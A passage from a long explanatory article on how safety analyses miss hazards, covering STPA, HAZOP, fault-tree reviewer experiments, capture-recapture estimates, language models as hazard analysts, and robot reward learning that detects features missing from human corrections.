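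| Method | Starting list | When it leads to the platform variable |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts and definitions of failure | Only if a part already measures alignment |
| Fault tree | A top event | If the analysts think of a stop away from a platform |
| HAZOP | Parameters and intended behaviour | If the intended behaviour mentions a platform |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and a control structure | If a hazard or responsibility mentions a platform |

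Engineers can check that they have considered every part, every guide word for every parameter, or every row of a context table. These checks can show that the analysis covers everything on its starting list, but they do not test whether the list is complete.

STPA has an advantage in finding missing variables because it starts from a short, general list of losses. People are more likely to agree on a complete list of losses for a train door than on a complete list of variables. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because gaps are easier to see in a short list.

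But analysts can still miss a variable when they work from losses to variables, as the train example shows. Suppose the train is standing at a station with the platform on its left, and the controller opens the doors on the right. A passenger could fall onto the track, which is one of the listed losses. Yet because the train is stopped and in a station, the situation matches none of the three hazards. It falls in row 6 of the context table, which marks opening the doors as safe. The missing variable is which side of the train the platform is on. Thomas's example is deliberately simple, and engineers could avoid the problem by defining alignment separately for each door, but they would first have to notice the need.

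If analysts using STPA find an unsafe action that matches no hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise them to consider adding or revising a hazard. An analyst who thought of the wrong-side doors could therefore correct the list, but the procedure does not guarantee that anyone will think of them.

The handbook also calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This claim covers the ways a command can go wrong, but not the contexts in which it does. According to Thomas, the list of types in early versions of STPA did not include commands that continue too long, and the group added them in 2011 after the context-table procedure revealed hazardous actions that earlier analyses had missed.

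Using several methods can help, because their starting lists have different gaps. In a HAZOP, the guide word "other than" might suggest doors opening on a side other than the platform's, and the engineers could then add the side to the context table. One method can also supply what another needs, since a fault tree starts from a top event that has to be identified some other way. Combining the methods gives a longer starting list, but nobody can show that it is complete.

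### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, treats this incompleteness as a normal part of the problem. While the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes these hazards to insufficient specifications or insufficient performance, which is close to the distinction between an omission and a perception error. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

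The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It does not apply to trains, but the door controller can illustrate the four groups. Suppose the engineers have added the platform variable and still have not thought about the side:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stop at a platform on the usual side | A stop on a bridge |
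| **Unknown** | A stop at a platform of an unusual colour | A stop with the platform on the other side |

Developers try to make the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios acceptably small. When a scenario is known, they can analyse it, change the design and test the change. They search for unknown scenarios by exposing the vehicle to varied conditions, for example through long road tests or randomised simulations. Once they find one, they can deal with it in the same way as other known scenarios.

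A scenario can be "known" to a system's operators but not to its hazard analysts, and it does not become part of the analysis until somebody tells the analysts about it. Uber's operators, for example, knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, but the company's path-prediction software did not account for this.

Testing can also give an upper bound on the remaining risk. If hazardous events of any kind occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, developers need about three million hours without an event. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to drive that many hours.

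Unlike the four methods, this calculation does not need a list of causes. The test cars may encounter a missing variable that nobody has named. But the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test and to the software version the developers tested. The developers also have to recognise hazardous events, which is easy for a crash but harder for a near miss that the car's software does not register.

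## How much hazard analyses miss, and why reviewers do not notice

A hazard analysis cannot show that its starting list is complete, so companies often ask someone else to check the finished document for gaps. Psychological experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing such gaps, even when they know the subject well.

### The car that would not start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". For every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, the students estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

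Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The experimenters also tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience, of whom 13 saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened one.

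| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had adjusted fully | "Other" in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The full adjustment is calculated from the answers of people who saw the whole tree. Students in that group attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems, a total of 46.8%. Students who saw the first shortened tree gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although the shortened tree contained no new information about batteries.

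Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same tree, the mechanics raised "other" by 41% of the necessary amount and the students by only 16%, though the groups of mechanics were too small to measure the difference precisely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

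In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore hide particular hazards and make the whole system look safer.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A visible battery branch brings flat batteries to mind, but nothing on the page prompts anyone to think of a missing ignition branch.
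- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a corroded wire may count it as a battery problem if there is no ignition branch to put it in.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, so that little can be left for "other".

The researchers varied the credibility of the cover story and found that it explained none of the underestimate. They separately observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and any ambiguity that the tree's designers could not remove made the problem worse.

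*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes another explanation, that people seem to start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. On the car tree, "other" would start at one seventh with all the branches present and at one quarter with three removed, which is 1.75 times as much. The students' estimate rose by about that factor for the first shortened tree, but it rose by a factor of 2.9 for the second, and the mechanics' estimate rose by a factor of 3.6, so the number of categories cannot be the whole explanation. The same work found less bias among people with more knowledge of the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

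These results suggest that "Is this list complete?" is a bad question to ask a reviewer. In the context table for train doors, which has no column for the platform, every row reminds the reviewer of moving trains and emergencies, but none reminds them of bridges. A broad heading such as "door opens at the wrong time" could make the omission even harder to notice, because the reviewer may feel that the heading already covers the bridge. Given the result on credibility, telling reviewers to be suspicious of the list probably wouldn't help much.

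It would make more sense for reviewers to list the hazards themselves before seeing the analysts' list, and then compare the two. This is an inference from the experiments, and it may not hold as well for new kinds of machines. The students already knew that cars have ignition systems and only needed a reminder, but a reviewer of a new kind of machine may never have heard of the missing hazard.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide. In related experiments on causes of death, Slovic and colleagues asked people to give the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of a million to one or better, they were right only 90% of the time.

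### What HAZOP teams overlook

Experiments with car trees cannot show how many hazards real analyses miss. For chemical plants, most of the evidence concerns HAZOP, which *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes as almost universally accepted. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

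*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, and that the field had lacked a theory for discussing this. The report examines the completeness of a risk analysis procedure during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. Following a plant provides a check that comparing documents does not, because building and running the plant can reveal hazards the analysis missed. But this can take years, and rare hazards may still not appear.

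Accident investigations provide a similar check. MacGregor's *Results Matter* cites a review of 21 major US incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing failure was that the hazard review had not identified a credible cause. Because the sample contains only plants that had accidents, it cannot be used to estimate the miss rate of an ordinary review.

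MacGregor then compared three ordinary HAZOPs with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). In PFFM, the facilitator follows the flow of material through the drawings before the meeting and lists the component failures and operator errors that could disturb it. At the meeting, the team works out the consequences of each and adds any causes missing from the list.

| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
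|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil facility | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit, part of a refinery | 688 | 1,470 |

The first two rows exclude duplicates. For the coking unit, MacGregor deleted the causes that were essentially the same in both reviews, which left 95 found only by HAZOP and 1,024 found only by PFFM.

Some of the gaps were missing interactions. Teams that had considered the failure of each pump and valve separately assumed that this also covered a power failure, but that can stop several pumps at once. Two of the three HAZOPs did not consider fire. The coking-unit HAZOP had also left whole pieces of equipment out of its scope. PFFM found another 425 causes there, and the team made 29 recommendations. One was about spilled antifoam, a process chemical, which could make it dangerous to reach the safety shower.

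MacGregor promotes PFFM, and the comparison favours it in other ways. Only the coking unit had a full PFFM review, which came after the HAZOP and used drawings that staff had checked against the plant. For the other two facilities, MacGregor compared the HAZOP results with worksheets prepared for a PFFM meeting that never took place. Those worksheets also missed causes that the HAZOP teams found. The team at the heavy-oil facility found five that nobody could have worked out from the drawings, such as problems with equipment location, and the team at the gas well thought of hail and forest fires.

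MacGregor estimates that one facilitator's reviews leave about 32 potentially serious incidents unidentified each year. This figure deserves little weight because it relies on guesses that a tenth of missed causes could release hazardous material and that a tenth of those lack adequate safeguards.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports that a competent, well-informed team will find nearly all major accident scenarios if it also analyses startup, shutdown and maintenance. However, it found that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it audited did not properly cover these periods, to which it attributes 70–80% of major accidents. If that is right, the largest gap comes from how managers set the scope before the team meets.

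### STPA against the older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) is the most direct test of STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took longer.

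The outcome measure suits STPA, which covers unsafe commands as well as component failures. It also counts only what the students wrote down, so it leaves out anything all three groups missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite an earlier case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes in which STPA identified hazards that a standard aerospace process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study.

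A much larger difference appears in a Delft master's thesis on Dutch railways, *System reliability analysis of interactions between ETCS, train drivers and dispatchers* (Aantjes, 2022). ETCS is a European train control system. Aantjes analysed a procedure for joining two trains that arrive from opposite directions. STPA identified 27 unsafe control actions and 70 loss scenarios, whereas a version of FMEA that also ranks failures had identified four issues. The scenarios included missing feedback and cases where a driver or dispatcher misunderstood the situation.

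STPA did not necessarily find 17 times as many hazards, because a loss scenario is one route to an unsafe command and a single gap can create several routes. For the train doors, three scenarios concern the same variable: there is no alignment sensor, the sensor's signal arrives late, or the controller ignores the signal. An analyst using another method might record all three as one issue. Counting missing variables would be more informative than counting rows, but nobody in these comparisons did so.

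The people doing the analysis also differ. Aantjes had no experience with STPA or railways but worked out the loss scenarios with system experts. Someone who spends months on a thesis may find more than a team that has a few days, regardless of method. Having one group apply both methods would not solve the problem, because what the group learned in the first analysis would help it in the second.

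Even when two methods use the same units and equally skilled analysts, their hazard counts do not show what fraction of the existing hazards each method found. If one method finds 70 hazards and another finds four, the first may have found 90% of those that exist or 10%. Researchers can measure the fraction found by planting known hazards in a design, but they can plant only hazards they have thought of.

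### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two independent hazard analyses of the same plant allow a similar *capture-recapture* estimate of the total number of hazards.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 24 on both lists:

1. Team A found 24 of team B's 30 hazards, or 80%.
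2. If team B's hazards are a fair sample, team A found about 80% of all hazards.
3. The total is therefore about 40/0.8 = 50.
4. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards, so both teams missed about four.

In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂/m.

The Process Improvement Institute has run experiments at several sites that would suit this method. Two equivalent expert teams analysed the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the misses were independent, both teams would have overlooked only 5% of 5% of the major scenarios, or one in 400.

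That is almost certainly too low, because some hazards are harder than others for any team to find. Suppose a plant has 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 50 hazards, and 41 of them are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 61. Since the combined list has 59, the teams would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed 41 of the 100.

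The formula goes wrong here because most of the hazards that both teams found are obvious, and the teams mistake their success at finding these for success at finding hazards in general. It also goes wrong when both teams use the same faulty drawing or the same incomplete description of what the doors should do. A hazard that neither team could have found does not affect the overlap, so the estimate omits it.

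Choosing teams with different backgrounds reduces this bias, but teams that specialise too much can reverse it, making the estimate too high. For example, a team of electricians and one of chemists might share few findings because each looked only at its own field.

The result also depends on deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. In MacGregor's coking-unit comparison, removing the shared causes took 593 entries off the HAZOP list but 446 off the PFFM list, because the two reviews divided causes differently and the HAZOP repeated some. Using 593 as the overlap gives an estimate of about 140 causes that both reviews missed, and using 446 gives about 560.

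### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can list many hazards in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for a second analyst. Much of the earlier work consists of case studies, such as Qi and colleagues' 2025 study of STPA with ChatGPT. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 3,000 real cases that certified engineers had analysed for car manufacturers' safety projects.

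Wu and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases of the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not. Each model received a description of the situation, including the road layout, weather, speeds and nearby traffic. It had to describe the hazardous event, its consequence and the people at risk, then rate the risk. Another language model scored the written answers against the engineers' own. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores correlated strongly with the scores certified engineers gave.

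With three worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given situation. Wu and colleagues still describe the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with those low scores. A common error was to leave out context such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

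In one example, the engineers described a car accelerating down a hill into a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model's description was of a rear-end collision on a straight road, and it omitted the slope and the distance. The printed input includes the distance but not the slope, so only the missing distance can fairly be counted as the model's error.

The risk ratings were worse. The engineers' ratings determine each hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D, or is QM if the hazard needs no special safety requirements. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple program with hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of level A to C hazards that they wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. A hazard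 rated QM stays on the list, but engineers who rely on that rating will not write a safety requirement for it.

SAFARI reports scores rather than the number of hazards missed or invented. More importantly, the input already includes the relevant variables and the malfunction, so the benchmark tests whether a model uses variables that people have chosen, which is easier than finding one they forgot.

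*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool in which a model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. For every command, the software then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts do not distinguish real hazards from spurious ones. The analysis can also be incomplete, because a command that the model leaves out of the control structure never gets a slot.

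In one experiment, Tetteh and colleagues did know how many items there were to find. They drew up 29 safety principles for such tools, ran the tool on a description of itself, and checked how many of the principles its analysis contained. A pair of strong models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15. A program scored the analyses by searching for particular wording, and it agreed only modestly with a language model used as a second judge. The tool's instructions also encoded the principles, which probably made the task easier. In an earlier test, coverage appeared to jump to 100%, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

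They also compared lists from different models, and matching entries by meaning instead of shared words raised the apparent agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. A difference that large would make a capture-recapture estimate almost useless. If two models list 50 hazards each, the estimated total is 125 with 20 matches but about 56 with 45 matches.

Even with better matching, close agreement between models would be weak evidence that a list is complete, because the models learn from much of the same text and probably overlook many of the same hazards. A model may be more useful for giving a human reviewer a second list to compare with the analysts' list, provided it produces its own without seeing theirs.

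## Detecting a missing feature from human corrections and demonstrations

Hazard analysts look for missing variables before anyone uses a system, but users' corrections can also reveal gaps later. Someone who sees a household robot tilting a full cup of coffee will probably grab its arm and straighten the cup, whether or not the designers thought of spills. Several research groups have tried to use such corrections, along with task demonstrations, to identify variables missing from a robot's list.

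### Rewards built from features

In reward learning, designers do not write the whole reward function. They list *features*, which are measured properties of behaviour such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a person, and the robot learns how much each one matters. The reward for a path is a weighted sum,

R(path) = θ₁φ₁(path) + θ₂φ₂(path) + …,

where each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. A negative weight on height means that the person wants the cup kept low. The robot estimates the weights from *demonstrations*, in which a person guides its arm through the whole task, or from *corrections*, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving.

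One simple method compares the corrected path with the planned one and shifts each weight in the direction of the difference:

new θ = old θ + α × (φ on the corrected path − φ on the planned path),

where α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the only listed feature is the cup's average height, its weight is 0, the planned height is 20 cm and α is 0.1. If a person pushes the arm down to 17 cm, the weight becomes −0.3 and the robot plans a lower path, as the person wanted.

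Now suppose the height was fine but the cup was tilting. The person twists the robot's hand to straighten the cup and accidentally lowers it by 3 cm. Tilt is not on the robot's list of features, so the robot registers only the change in height, and the weight on height again becomes −0.3. The robot then carries the cup lower but just as tilted. If the person lifts the arm back up, the weight moves in the opposite direction.

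Keeping a range of possible weights instead of a single estimate doesn't help the robot. Every weight in the range is a weight on height, so the robot can be unsure how much height matters but cannot consider that the push was about something else.

### Testing whether any listed feature explains a choice

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed a test for this situation. It uses a standard model of imperfect choice, in which the probability that a person chooses a path is proportional to

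e^(β × R(path)).

The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always chooses the best path when β is very large. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour and treat it as a measure of how well the listed features explain that behaviour.

For example, suppose the cup can travel along a low, a middle or a high path, and the robot considers only height. Someone who wants the cup low would give the three paths rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The model then predicts these choices:

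| β | Chance of choosing the low path | Chance of choosing the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

If the person takes the low path, a high β fits best. But if they take the middle path because it is the only one that keeps the cup upright, the best fit is β = 0. Assuming they want the cup high doesn't help, because the middle path is still only second best and has the same probability at each β. Since no weight on height can explain the choice with a high β, the list of features is probably missing something.

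Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the test to full demonstrations with three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The procedure was:

1. List 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The weights all have the same overall size, since otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give identical predictions.
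2. For each pair of weights and β, calculate how probable the demonstration is compared with 1,500 sample paths.
3. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each pair.
4. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every combination of weights, conclude that the features do not explain the demonstration.

### A faster test for corrections

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

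estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort.

Suppose k is 7, for an arm with seven joints, and λ is 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, with a squared effort of 10 when 9 would have been enough. The estimated β is 7/2 = 3.5. Someone who straightens the cup also uses a squared effort of 10, but a squared effort of 1 would have produced the same small drop in height. The estimated β is then 7/18, or about 0.4, because a person who wanted only the drop probably wouldn't have pushed so hard.

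To decide what counts as a low β, the researchers told people what to correct, collected their pushes, and recorded the distribution of β when the feature was on the list and when it was not. The robot can use these distributions to convert a new β into a probability that the push concerned a listed feature, then reduce the change in the weight accordingly. If that probability is about 0.1, the weight on height would move by roughly 0.03 instead of 0.3.

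### How well the test worked

In the first experiment, 12 people each pushed a seven-jointed robot arm once as it carried a cup. The researchers then varied which features the software had. The estimated β was significantly higher when those features included the one the person had been correcting.

In the second experiment, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, the robot with the β test finished significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the feature was present, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the test, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they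 wanted. This makes sense, because the test stops the robot from learning the wrong behaviour but does not teach it the desired one. The 2018 and 2020 papers both report these two experiments, so the 2020 paper is not a replication.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low, the robot could stop and ask for clarification if it shares a task with a person, or discard the correction and carry on if it is only assisting. Discarding is a poor choice if the missing feature concerns safety. In the 2018 paper's main example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The β test keeps the robot from wrongly learning to move closer to the table, but the robot still does not learn to keep away from her.

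### Careless people and correlated features

A low β can also mean that the person was careless. Someone who does not care which path the cup takes will often choose the middle one, and β = 0 fits that choice best whether it came from indifference or from an unlisted preference for an upright cup. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

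More data could help, but only if the robot looks at more than β. Someone choosing at random among three paths has a 1 in 59,049 chance of taking the middle one ten times in a row. Such a run suggests that the person has a reason for the choice, yet β stays at 0 throughout. Separately checking whether unexplained choices are consistent could therefore rule out carelessness, although consistent choices may still reflect habit or an awkward arm position.

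Demonstrations from 12 people in the 2020 study produced a false alarm of this kind. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the optimal path goes straight down and then along the tabletop. Single demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained even though the feature was on the list. With all 12 demonstrations together, the method identified the right feature with reasonably high confidence.

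The opposite error is more dangerous. The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, although distance from the body was not a listed feature. β was correctly low from one starting position. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and the method inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. A robot that learned this would keep its distance from people only when avoiding the laptop also took it away from them.

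Longer feature lists make this error more likely, because with enough features, some combination will fit almost any single demonstration. Designers therefore need more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to rule out every wrong explanation.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

A low β shows that a feature may be missing but not which one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as the cue to ask the person to teach the missing feature directly.

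The person provides *feature traces*. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, they place its hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it steadily away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. Each trace ranks the states along it, and a neural network φ learns to reproduce the ranking through

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

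A few traces provide a lot of data because every pair of states in a trace is a comparison. Ten 39-state traces give 7,410 ordered pairs in total. The method adds 90 more pairs so that all the starting points score about the same, and so do all the end points. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and updates that weight using the correction it could not explain.

Bobu and colleagues compared feature traces with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one feature missing from the list, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations were longer. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the expert-taught ones than to random ones, and still produced better rewards than the network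 trained on expert demonstrations.

Nearly all of these people were men, and all had a technical background. More importantly, the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study does not show whether someone who grabs a robot's arm on impulse can identify what bothered them and turn it into traces. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort.

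Someone also has to choose the raw measurements from which the network builds the feature. The researchers had the positions of the joints and objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on both was difficult because the network learned accidental correlations, so they used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. To teach the robot about a tilting cup, they had to decide in advance that orientation was the relevant measurement. A robot without a thermometer can't learn that the coffee is too hot, however many traces it is given.

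*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them. Teaching features first could supply missing ones before the robot makes a mistake, but only those the person thinks to teach.

### Learning constraints from detours

Demonstrations can also reveal a missing constraint. If a skilled driver takes the long way round when a shorter route is available, something may be wrong with the shorter one. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this into a procedure:

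1. Take a demonstration that is safe and, apart from the unknown constraint, as cheap as possible.
2. Generate cheaper paths that satisfy all the known constraints.
3. Conclude that each cheaper path breaks the unknown constraint somewhere, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.
4. Find the sets of unsafe places that are consistent with all the paths, safe and unsafe.

In one example, a 5 × 5 grid contains a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256, because every square the demonstrator crossed must be safe. Only three remain once each shorter path the demonstrator avoided is assumed to cross at least one forbidden square.

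Further demonstrations could not separate those three, because no task in that grid would produce a shorter path that crossed only one of the uncertain squares. Chou and colleagues also prove that, in general, if a system can move at most Δx in one step, the method can identify a state as unsafe with certainty only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. Any path to the interior crosses this outer band first, so the band alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the interior.

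The method relies on the designers knowing everything else the demonstrator cares about. If a driver takes a longer road because it is quieter, and noise is not in the cost function, the method will mark part of the shorter road as unsafe. It also requires a known set of features for describing the constraint.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to classify each combination of state and action as permitted or forbidden, so it can handle continuous, high-dimensional problems without dividing them into a grid. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching its goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker route in the simulator, but in the real world there is a lion on it, so an expert takes the upper one. The agent learns from the expert's detour to avoid the lower bridge.

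This keeps the agent safe as long as the lion doesn't move. But if the state describes only the agent's position, the agent has learned a rule about a bridge rather than about lions. If the lion moves to the upper bridge, the learned constraint will send the agent to the lion. In effect, the method has used the agent's position as a stand-in for the missing variable, much as the robot in the cup study used the laptop as a stand-in for a person.

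Low and Kumar point out that people often find it easier to recognise an unsafe sequence of actions than to demonstrate a safe one. Their safety model learns constraints from labelled sequences, and the controller needs a summary of the history as well as the current state. When they gave it only the current state, it could not fully comply with the learned constraints.

### Language models that propose or filter features

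Designers could also ask a language model for features before collecting any demonstrations. A model would very probably mention tilt if asked what matters when a robot carries coffee past a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that language models can generate features from a task description, but does not test this. Designers can use a suggested feature only if they can calculate it from the robot's measurements.

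Their own system uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to shorten an existing list of features. In one simulation, the list contained four features that mattered to the task and four that did not (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). The model judged each feature separately, with instructions to keep it only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it if in doubt. This makes sense for apples and forks, and it spares people pointless questions. But the same instructions would tend to remove a feature that matters only in rare situations, so the filter could itself cause an error of omission.

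### Asking about features that demonstrations leave unclear

Merker and colleagues mainly address features that are listed but that the demonstrations leave unclear, rather than features missing from the list. They assume the robot's list is complete, and the robot tries to identify which features on it are unclear. For example, someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from this whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

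They replace the single β with one for each feature, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the prediction. If a person pays no attention to feature i, βᵢ is 0 and every weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method finds such features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. A feature that people control carefully should vary little. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and record each feature's typical variance with and without attention. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best matches the variances it observes. It names these features to the person, asks for new demonstrations that focus on them, and gives those demonstrations more weight for the named features and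 less for the others.

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and could request up to five more. Asking about features selected by the variance test generally improved the learned reward faster than asking about random ones, although the advantage depended on which features were neglected.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people guided a real arm. Before requesting demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in all three conditions, 216 in total. The average changes in the normalised reward were:

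| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The researchers always chose the correct feature for the robot to name. The study therefore tests whether naming a feature helps people teach, but not whether the variance test finds the right one.

The improvement of 0.021 also depended on giving the named feature extra weight during learning. Without that weight, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017, probably because people who focused on one feature controlled the others less, so a robot that treats their demonstrations as evidence about every feature underestimates how much the others matter. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. In practice, though, the weighting is justified only if the robot has told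 people what to focus on, so naming the feature is still useful.

People did not find the task significantly easier when the robot named a feature. Five people preferred that condition, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. The robot's request was also ambiguous. When it said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a comfortable working distance and others moved as far away as they could.

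If tilt were absent from the list, this robot would not calculate tilt's variance and could never ask about it. The β test might show that a feature was missing, but not which one. Neither study tried combining the two methods, but a low β could prompt people to extend the list, and the variance test could then check whether they had demonstrated the new feature clearly.

### Variables that no input has touched

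All of these methods depend on a person reacting to the missing variable. Suppose a robot learns to carry hot coffee in a home without children, and its list has no feature for closeness to a child. The people teaching it would care a great deal about this if a child were there. But their demonstrations contain no child, so the missing feature φ has the same value c on every path they could choose. If w is the weight they would give it, the probability of a path is

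e^(β(R + wc)) / (sum of e^(β(R′ + wc)) over all available paths R′).

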